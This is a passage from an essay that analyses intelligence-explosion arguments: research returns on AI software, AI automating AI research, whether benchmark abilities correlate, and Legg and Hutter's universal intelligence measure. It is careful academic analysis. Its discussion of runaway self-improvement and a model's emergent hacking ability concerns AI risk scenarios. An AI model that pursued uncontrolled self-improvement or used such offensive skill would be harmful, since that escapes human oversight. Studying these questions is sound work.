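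Bostrom uses history to argue for the last row. If the capacity of AI systems has doubled every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I. On his model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence would then grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and become infinite at 18. Thorstad replies that both historical assumptions are wrong. Hardware capacity doubled regularly, but intelligence did not keep pace with it. Effort was also far from constant, since the research needed to double chip capacity rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad's correction seems right, and it removes Bostrom's reason for expecting the fastest kind of growth but leaves the other two rows open.

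Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that recalcitrance may well rise with intelligence. A system might make the easy improvements first and then have to search ever longer for the next one. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement approaches a constant, and growth is linear rather than exponential. He adds that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. The lack of units also weakens Benthall's own contrast, since linear growth on one scale can be exponential on another.

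His more concrete argument concerns prediction, which he considers part of intelligence in any domain. He models a predictor that starts with *prior* probabilities for various hypotheses and updates them on data by Bayes's theorem. Such a system can improve in four ways. It can calculate its updates more accurately until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limits of its hardware. Better priors would help, but the system has no intelligent way to change them, because a prior is by definition whatever it hasn't learned from data. It can also get better data, but only by interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve very far merely by rewriting itself, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and storage.

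The argument works against an isolated machine that becomes superintelligent by thought alone. It is weaker against a company whose AI systems buy chips, run experiments and collect data. The limits may also be very far above us, as Chalmers said of limits in general, and Benthall does not estimate how far. But he usefully narrows the question to the abilities that "concern intelligence augmentation itself", since those are the ones that matter for an explosion. G plays this role in the restated argument.

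### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate how growing research effort compares with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They imagine that AI systems do all the work of improving AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Their measure, *r*, is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative software research doubles. Software "doubles" when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when the researchers improve enough to raise their total output as much as doubling their number would.

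In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months there are two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, and the one after that 18. Two researchers need three months for six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months for 18, so progress slows down. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though in reality physical limits would intervene. In both cases ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad says they do. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, the factor by which the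 workforce grows, and slows down if it grows by more.

An *r* of exactly 1 marks the boundary. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the model gives these times for software to improve about a thousandfold:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | About four and a half years |
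| 1 | The same | Ten months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | Under three months |

This differs from strict tracking. Chalmers's definition of creation capacity, G′, doesn't specify how long a system may take to build its successor or how much computing it may use, whereas *r* takes account of both. If G is software efficiency and every generation lasts equally long, strict tracking holds when *r* is 1 or more and fails when *r* is below 1. Even when it fails, software can improve a thousandfold within five years, as the top row of the table shows. A critic who proves that *r* is 0.7 has refuted premise 1 on this reading and shown that progress will slow, but hasn't refuted the conclusion that G will reach very high levels.

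The two also describe different things, since strict tracking compares individual systems while *r* describes a whole research effort. Using *r* therefore avoids the difficulty about whether "us" means the average programmer or the industry. But *r* counts a doubling of the number of ordinary engineers as a doubling of software, and whether a larger group counts as a more intelligent system is a matter of definition. The estimates therefore measure growth in research output, and a defender who uses them has to choose that as G.

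### What the estimates show

We can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing growth in human research with growth in software efficiency. Most of the figures that Eth and Davidson use come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and the rest come from their own calculations or earlier ones.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | 1.1 |
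| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very rough |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 |
| Computing hardware | About 7 |

The hardware figures help to answer Thorstad, who uses chips as his main example of ideas becoming harder to find. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, roughly once every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort. So research productivity in a field can fall 18-fold while *r* stays well above 1. Chip capacity did not grow explosively, because better chips did not themselves do chip research.

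For AI software, Eth and Davidson start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it upward. Gains from training methods multiply with gains from techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning, which could as much as double *r*. New capabilities that the efficiency figures miss could double it again. This gives them a best guess of about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips stays fixed in their scenario, whereas past researchers had increasing computing power for their experiments.

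This last correction matters most and is the hardest to get right. If growing computing power produced much of the progress, the data overstate what human researchers would have achieved without it. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips, and that researchers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems it had trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. These are good reasons to think that a fixed supply of chips wouldn't halt progress, but they don't establish how far *r* would fall.

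Training time might be another bottleneck, since a new system can take months to train. But if researchers make training 30 times as efficient, they can train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson think that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, but see no reason to expect those limits to lie just above the first systems that can do all the research. They call an explosion "at least decently likely" if the number of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson estimates a chance of about 60% that such an explosion fits more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that it fits in more than ten.

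These probabilities are informed guesses. The range from 0.5 to 2 includes the critical value of 1, and so does the image-recognition estimate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1, and argues that the data behind them are poor. Nobody has a good measure of research input or software output. Epoch AI, for example, used the number of researchers in a field as a proxy for research input, which counts a brilliant researcher the same as a mediocre one. The estimates show that premise 1 isn't absurd for this choice of G, but not that it is true, and they give no evidence about whether *r* would stay high for the ten or more doublings that an explosion requires.

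### AI that does AI research

In 2026, discussion of self-improving AI has centred on the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which is also ambiguous. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of its researchers report that some people use the phrase whenever AI contributes anything to improving AI, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or no longer needs humans. Someone who uses evidence of recursive self-improvement in the weak sense to argue for it in a stronger sense equivocates, much as Thorstad thinks Chalmers did.

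*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. It instead defines *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing for training. The paper warns against treating full automation of AI research as sufficient for this. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, for example, progress can slow down even though AI systems do all the research.

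According to METR's note, the most uncertain part of these models is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable, which is roughly the difference between G and G′. Progress might accelerate and then fizzle out because data, computing or experiments run short, or because AI systems improve in ways that don't make them better at research. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, so they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

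AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at first wrote all the code, then used short snippets from chatbots, and now have agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before an early version of its coding tool came out, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid AI computing in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise since late July reflects early access to a new model.

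These measure code and spending, not how much faster the research goes. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing. The research then goes at most 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% still takes as long. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies here. Even a large and lasting gain in speed would show only that AI contributes to AI research, while premise 1 requires that contribution to grow in proportion to the systems' improvement.

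Early gains may also lead us to overestimate later ones. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) respond to observers who say that AI agents can now contribute to frontier research by themselves but pick only the low-hanging fruit. They compare an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, we can infer little from its fast start about how quickly it will clear the tree. More capable agents may reach higher, but whether they reach high enough to make up for the missing low fruit is again the question about *r*.

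A model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the current pace of progress even harder to interpret. The model uses a single number to compare the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. When the number exceeds 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. But progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. The paper therefore recommends measuring the feedback itself, including how much of each improvement carries over into the next system and how long each development cycle takes.

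## Whether other capacities rise with it

Suppose that programming skill does amplify itself and leads to systems that program a hundred times as well as any team of humans. Whether this matters outside the software business depends on the restated argument's other premise, the correlation premise. In this case, the premise is that a high enough level of programming skill would guarantee any given level of, say, scientific or strategic skill.

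### Chalmers's defence of the premise

Chalmers calls the ways in which this premise could fail *correlation obstacles*. For example, programming ability might explode without making systems any better at solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace. He says it is "a substantive open question" how far we can expect cognitive capacities to correlate, though he suspects that enough of them will rise together to make any explosion an interesting one.

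He weakens the premise in two ways, by restricting it to one class of systems and by requiring G to track only the creation capacity H′. Both changes help, but each leaves a defender with something else to show.

Suppose the argument is restricted to the class of systems whose reasoning score is at least a tenth of their programming score. Within this class, reasoning loosely tracks programming by definition, since any system that scores above 10,000 for programming must score above 1,000 for reasoning. But each system in the series must then build a successor that also belongs to the class. A system that could build a far better programmer, but not one that reasons well enough to qualify, can't continue the series. The restriction therefore moves the question of whether reasoning keeps up with programming from the correlation premise to the premise about self-amplification. Chalmers is right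 that one class of systems is enough, but a defender still has to find a class for which both premises are plausible.

Tracking H′ instead of H helps more, and Chalmers thinks it plausible that design ability correlates more strongly with the capacity to create able systems than with the abilities themselves. But an engineer who wants to build a system that is good at chemistry needs examples of good chemistry to train it on and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Better design skill doesn't automatically supply these. They are easy to get in programming, where you can run the code to see whether it works, but in diplomacy it may take decades to find out whether a treaty was a good idea. G might therefore track H′ for some capacities and not for others.

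### Two senses of "correlate"

Tracking is a claim about what would happen if G rose, including to levels that no system has reached. Its name suggests that correlations are evidence for it, but a correlation summarises differences among things that already exist. Two quantities correlate across a group if the members with more of one tend to have more of the other. The correlation coefficient is 1 if the two rise together along a perfectly straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

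Here are four invented AI systems whose abilities grow mainly with the amount of computing used to train them. The last row shows system D after extra training in programming alone.

| System | Computing | Programming | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| B | 40 | 37 | 43 |
| C | 60 | 64 | 58 |
| D | 80 | 79 | 84 |
| D, after extra training | 80 | 150 | 84 |

Across systems A to D, programming and chemistry scores have a correlation of 0.98, but when D's programming score nearly doubles, its chemistry score doesn't change. The two abilities were correlated because they had a common cause, just as foot size and reading ability are correlated in children because both increase with age.

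Correlation can mislead even when one ability depends on the other. In the earlier example of a reasoning score that rises with programming but never reaches 200, the two scores correlate at more than 0.999 among systems scoring between 100 and 110 in programming, yet the tracking fails. Conversely, suppose political judgment is unrelated to programming until the programming score reaches 1,000, and equals it from then on. Systems scoring between 100 and 110 in programming would show no correlation, but the tracking would hold.

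Chalmers uses "correlate" in both senses. He means the statistical relation when he warns that measures which correlate with certain capacities among humans may not do so among machines. He needs something like tracking when he says that a capacity will explode only to the extent that it correlates with a self-amplifying one. He also says that design ability may correlate "only weakly" with other capacities, which makes sense for the statistical relation but not for loose tracking, because loose tracking either holds or doesn't. His formal argument uses only tracking. But someone who accepts the correlation premise because test scores correlate is relying on evidence about the statistical relation, and so equivocates by Stoneham's standard.

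A common cause doesn't always undermine the premise, however, because the proof needs tracking only along one line of descent. If each generation surpasses the last because its creators found, say, a more efficient way to train models on everything, then skill in programming and skill in chemistry will keep rising together, even if neither affects the other. If its creators instead trained it harder on programming, the two skills may not rise together. In the scenario that Eth and Davidson model, the number of chips stays fixed, so nobody can raise every ability just by adding chips, though better general training methods could still do so. But a company that wanted faster AI research would also have a strong incentive to train its systems for AI research in particular.

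### Why human abilities go together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the evidence for this is among the strongest in psychology. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor, *g*, accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in performance. Researchers have also found the same pattern in orangutans, dogs and deer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that estimates of *g* from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that *g* strongly predicts job performance, education and health.

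Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, which is this statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity in people's heads that produces the pattern. Cosma Shalizi calls *g* an artefact, and his objection is to inferring the second from the first. If every test correlates positively with every other, the leading component of the scores must give every test a positive weight, whatever caused the correlations. Finding a general factor therefore adds nothing to the fact that the correlations are positive.

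What happens to other abilities when one rises depends on why test scores are correlated. Suppose first that psychological *g* exists and is something like mental speed, as the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought. Practising the tricks of one test would then leave the other scores unchanged, while faster thinking would raise them all.

Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916, that each test samples many small, independent abilities and that the samples overlap. If there were 1,000 such abilities and each test drew on 500 of them at random, any two tests would share about 250, half of what each uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the human figure, even though nothing in the example resembles a general intelligence. If someone improved all 500 abilities behind one test by the same amount, her score on another test would rise by about half as much.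 But if she improved only the abilities that the other test doesn't use, her score on that test wouldn't rise.

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed a *mutualism* model, in which abilities raise one another as a person develops. Suppose programming settles at 50 plus half the reasoning score, and reasoning at 50 plus half the programming score. Both settle at 100. If engineers then push programming up to 1,000 and hold it there, reasoning climbs to 550, and it can reach any level if programming goes high enough. This is loose tracking, and it doesn't require a single underlying capacity. Shalizi could therefore be right about *g* while the correlation premise is true.

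This should not reassure us much. One ability might stop helping another past some point, as happens when reasoning is limited to 200. Human mutualism also depends on how people learn over many years, and an AI system that improves at programming may not learn anything else. The human data don't settle which explanation is right even for humans, whose abilities vary over a tiny range compared with what the explosion argument requires.

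### What the benchmark scores show

Researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The models take the place of people, and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) take the place of mental tests.

Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All 12 correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the scores. This pattern is stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores more reliable. The tests may also have been more alike than those given to people, which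 normally include tests of spatial ability.

Newer analyses also find one dominant dimension. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 tasks from a leaderboard of openly available models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations from a commercial leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, counting the same model at two settings as two. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind an index that gives each model one score.

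| Analysis | Tests | Share of the leading dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Zhu | 12 | 74.5% of the variance that the tests share |
| Epoch AI | Up to 39 | About half of all variance |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the analyses use different methods and two of them count only the shared variance. But the agreement is impressive, and it is enough to show that a model that is good at one benchmark tends to be good at others, though that isn't all we want to know.

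Larger and newer models are better at nearly everything, which complicates these results. In Kearns's data, model size accounts for nearly half of the differences between models on the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and some pairs became slightly negatively correlated. Zhu did the same with release dates, which account for about half of the differences on his leading factor. Removing their effect lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is so large that the true drop could be zero. Zhu points out that this adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are built with better data and methods.

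Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own collection of benchmarks, where the median correlation is 0.73. Almost any two benchmarks with scores for models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate, because the old models do badly on both and the new ones do well. Reading and running speed would correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 16 for the same reason.

Still, the correlation after adjusting for size is 0.48, about as high as the human figure, so size doesn't explain all of it. The rest could partly reflect a real dependence of some abilities on others, but it could also come from shared training data or from developers who spend more on every ability than their rivals do.

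The number of dimensions also depends on how the scores are scaled. Kearns argues that the single dominant factor is a stand-in for size. He finds two large factors and a smaller one instead when his model treats size as a cause of the abilities and converts each score to a value on an S-shaped curve. But he finds almost the same three factors when he only converts the scores. The rescaling therefore seems to account for most of the change, and it could likewise determine whether a capacity counts as self-amplifying.

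Krakauer examines whether the general factor is stable over time by comparing models on four benchmarks in successive periods. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the leading component accounted for 92% of the variance. Among four released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64%, and the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.43. A critic of the correlation premise would expect this pattern, since a new kind of training appears to have raised some abilities more than others. But as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are far too few to establish it. Scores may also have bunched near the top of the easier benchmarks, which would weaken the correlations because the models would hardly differ on those tests.

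Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations for why a single dimension accounts for so much, which is the question that matters most for Chalmers's premise. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve models by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Past AI systems offer examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless at anything else, while early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

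The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component of the scores. Models that rank high on it do well at agentic tasks, such as using a computer, but less well at vision and very hard mathematics. The essay calls it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this didn't make its models of that period exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, and the essay puts little weight on it. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training material, though they might spend heavily even if the training carried over well to other tasks.

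Zhu tested how well a model's scores on 11 other benchmarks predict its score on benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variance. A three-factor profile did slightly better with linear methods, at 81%, but worse with decision-tree methods. So a model's overall standing predicts its performance on work-like tasks well, though a single number may miss some further structure. This is still a prediction about existing models, and it would hold equally well in the contingent world.

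In the deep world, the correlation premise is plausible unless some abilities have a ceiling. In the contingent world, G doesn't track H, but it may track H′, because a company with much better AI designers could do the separate work for each ability more quickly. Somebody would still have to choose to do that work, so the contingent world is compatible with an explosion in many capacities but gives less reason to expect one in capacities that nobody is trying to produce.

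### Did skill at hacking come with skill at coding?

An ability that arose without anyone aiming at it would be evidence for the deep world. A recent candidate is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and found it a step up from earlier leading models. When told to attack vulnerable networks and given access to them, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

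Accounts of where this skill came from differ. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told Axios that sophisticated reasoning gives Mythos Preview the skills of an advanced security researcher. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic itself claimed only that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these capabilities, and that they resulted from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That claim is consistent with the model having trained on a great deal of text about security, and on coding exercises in which it learned to find bugs, some of which are security flaws.

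Even if we accept Anthropic's account, the case doesn't show that better coding alone produces better hacking, because coding, reasoning and autonomy all improved at once. Anthropic describes a "striking leap" over its previous best model on many benchmarks. In the invented table, this is like the step from system C to system D, where everything rises together, rather than D's extra training in programming. A defender of the correlation premise can still use the case, since it suggests that developers' current methods of improving their models also raise abilities they weren't aiming at. If later generations improve by similar methods, that may be all the tracking the argument needs for hacking.

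A direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, give one a great deal of extra practice at programming, and compare them on everything else. Epoch AI proposes an easier test, finding a benchmark that measures an unusual ability and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what developers used in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual for a particular model.

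Hacking is also about as close to programming as any dangerous skill could be. An attacker reads code, writes code and looks for mistakes in it, so on Thomson's picture the two tests would draw on mostly the same small abilities. A system can also try an attack on a simulated network thousands of times and learn at once whether it worked. Persuasion and laboratory biology look like harder cases. To learn what persuades people, a system needs their reactions, and to learn what works in a laboratory, it needs someone to run experiments and report the results, including failures caused by poor pipetting. These abilities might also rise with programming, perhaps because a good general reasoner can learn a lot from books, but we can infer little about that from the evidence on hacking.

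### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we shouldn't expect abilities to be correlated in machines the way they are in humans. They build on Susan Schneider's idea of a *savant system*, which far surpasses people at some tasks and falls far below them at others. They call intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has a body and has to find food and mates. AI systems have neither our evolutionary history nor our kind of brain, so we should expect their pattern of strengths and weaknesses to differ from ours.

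If this is right, we can't draw conclusions about machines from the human *g* factor, which is a fact about one species. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but it doesn't follow that they can do whatever an above-average person can. The correlations have exceptions even among people. Some people have a severe cognitive disability and one extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date across several centuries.

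Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss programs that identify objects in photographs. Changes to an image that no human can see may cause such a program to give a wildly wrong answer. Some researchers took this as proof that the programs had learned nothing about the objects. Later experiments suggested that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people don't notice. A program can therefore do as well as we do on ordinary photographs by working in a very different way. If two human abilities go together because they use the same machinery in the brain, a system that achieves the first in a different way may not acquire the second.

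In benchmark studies, abilities correlate more strongly among AI models than among people, but this doesn't show that the models' strengths and weaknesses resemble ours. Every model could be superb at recalling facts and poor at reading a clock face, and the correlations would still be high as long as better models were better at both. Benchmarks also measure mostly what developers have been trying to improve.

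The best reply is that abilities can loosely track one another without matching the human profile. A system could program a thousand times as well as we do and negotiate only twice as well, and its negotiation might still pass any given level if its programming improved enough. Odd mistakes show that some abilities lag behind others, but not that those abilities have a ceiling, which is what the critic needs to show. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves deny that a bizarre error proves a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that we lack it. Their case against ranking all minds on one scale doesn't undermine the restated argument either, because that argument never combines different abilities into a single score.

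Chilson and Schwitzgebel do make one prediction that conflicts with the premise. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours, even over machines that are extremely good at most of what professors and graduate students do. For those capacities, loose tracking would fail. A defender could fall back on H′ and point out that designers who know where their systems are weak can work on the weakness, or give the next system a different architecture. That is reasonable, but it assumes the designers can measure the weakness and get the data to correct it, which is easiest for abilities that machines are already good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't say which advantages people will keep, and it matters a great deal whether these include any ability a dangerous system would need.

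## Using one formal measure of intelligence throughout

Chalmers removed the ambiguity by dropping the word "intelligence". A defender could instead keep the word, define it once with a mathematical formula, and use that definition in every premise. This prevents equivocation, because "more intelligent" always means "has a higher score". A formula can also specify how much each kind of behaviour counts, which Chalmers's behavioural stipulation left open. But every premise then has to be true of the score, and the reasons people had for believing a premise when the word was vague may not support the redefined version.

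### Universal intelligence

The best-known formula comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) compares definitions by psychologists and others, and concludes that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It then puts this definition into mathematical form. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

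The agent's *universal intelligence*, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ.

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. How the agent works inside makes no difference.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1.
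- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits have very high complexity.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

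The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula.

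Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low Υ, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above it, because simple learning helps in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

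### A ceiling on the explosion

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a commentary on Chalmers's paper, points out that Υ always lies between 0 and 1 and that AIXI has the highest possible value. "At face value", he says, this makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He compares this to a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games, where nobody can play more intelligently than an optimal strategy allows. Chess has an optimal strategy too, but finding it takes so much computing that programs can only get closer to it.

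Υ's maximum of 1 matters if Υ plays the role of G, the capacity that drives the series. If humans score 0.3, no system can score more than about 3.3 times as much. If each system scores 1.1 times as much as its creator, the twelfth generation reaches 0.94, and the thirteenth would have to score 1.04. Strict tracking therefore can't continue indefinitely, and Chalmers's first premise in its original form is false of Υ whatever the facts about AI. His weaker version needs strict tracking only until the series reaches superintelligence, so the maximum doesn't rule it out if superintelligence begins below 1. If superintelligence means 100 times the human score, that requires humans to score below 0.01.

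Nobody knows how humans would score on this measure. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might do about as well as we do. If so, there could already be AI+ in this sense, without any of the consequences that people associate with it. Hutter doubts that we are near the top. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, so he thinks the series plausibly extends well beyond us, though he can't rule out that we are already close to the limit.

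He also considers replacing a chess program's intelligence, I, with 1/(1 − I), which goes to infinity as I approaches 1. This is the same trick that turned a bounded programming score into an unbounded one, and he finds the original scale more plausible. But he adds that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in Υ might decide who survives, as a split second can decide a race. This is a fair point, but it concerns the effects of a lead in Υ rather than the score itself. Hutter himself distinguishes "numerical" intelligence, the score, from "real" intelligence, what we would intuitively call intelligence. Someone who proves a premise about the first and draws a conclusion about the second is again using two senses of "intelligence".

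If Υ is the measure throughout, gains in speed also don't count as gains in intelligence. The agent and the environment take turns, and Υ depends on turns rather than seconds, so a program that gives the same answers a thousand times faster has the same Υ. Legg and Hutter intended this. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Hutter observes that if a virtual world were sped up along with everyone in it, the inhabitants would notice nothing. By this measure, Chalmers's hypothetical being that does the work of the Manhattan Project in one second is no more intelligent than the Manhattan Project itself, considered as a single agent. Running many copies of a program might still raise Υ if together they chose better actions than one could, but Hutter sees no clear link between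 how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

### Does a higher score make a better designer?

For Υ to amplify itself, systems with a higher Υ must be proportionately better at creating systems with a high Υ. The formula doesn't guarantee this. It covers AI design, since one environment could reward an agent for writing programs that do well on some test. But if the shortest description of that environment is 100 bits long, its weight is less than 10<sup>−30</sup>. Being the best AI designer in the world rather than a hopeless one would then barely raise an agent's Υ.

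A defender may reply that an agent with a high Υ has to be good at learning in general, so it could presumably learn to design AI. This is reasonable for the kinds of system that engineers are likely to build, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a result that shows it isn't true of every system. For any agent, including AIXI, there is a second agent that uses a table to copy what the first would do in every possible situation during the first *k* turns, then repeats a single action forever. Leike and Hutter use a version of Υ in which distant rewards count for less, so if *k* is large enough, the second agent's score is as close to the first's as you like. A copy of AIXI made this way could score almost as high as AIXI, yet if someone asked it after turn *k* to design a successor, it would only repeat its one action.

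The table would be far too big to build, and a defender can exclude it by restricting the premise to one class of systems, as Chalmers does. But the defender then needs evidence that, within that class, systems with a higher Υ are also better at creating systems with a high Υ, and nobody has that evidence.

Evidence about how Υ changes would be hard to collect, because nobody can calculate Υ. No program can work out K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe Υ as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach its value but never finish the calculation. Υ is still meaningful. Legg and Hutter compare it to randomness, which mathematicians can define as the absence of any regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. But anyone who claims that Υ rises by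 10% per generation must rely on the results of some other test.

### Does a high score bring what people care about?

Υ could instead serve as H, the capacity whose rise makes the explosion important. The correlation premise then fails as Chalmers first stated it, because Υ has a maximum value that no amount of, say, programming ability can raise it above. The weaker version of the premise requires only that some reachable level of programming ability guarantee a superhuman Υ.

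Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a high Υ would perform well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, which would make it a powerful and flexible technology. But most of what people hope or fear from AI would happen in one environment, the actual world. Its shortest description is surely much longer than 100 bits, so it has almost no weight in the score, and two agents whose scores agree to 30 decimal places could differ enormously in how well they do in it. The score is a better guide if agents that succeed in complex environments also succeed in simple ones, as people mostly do, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

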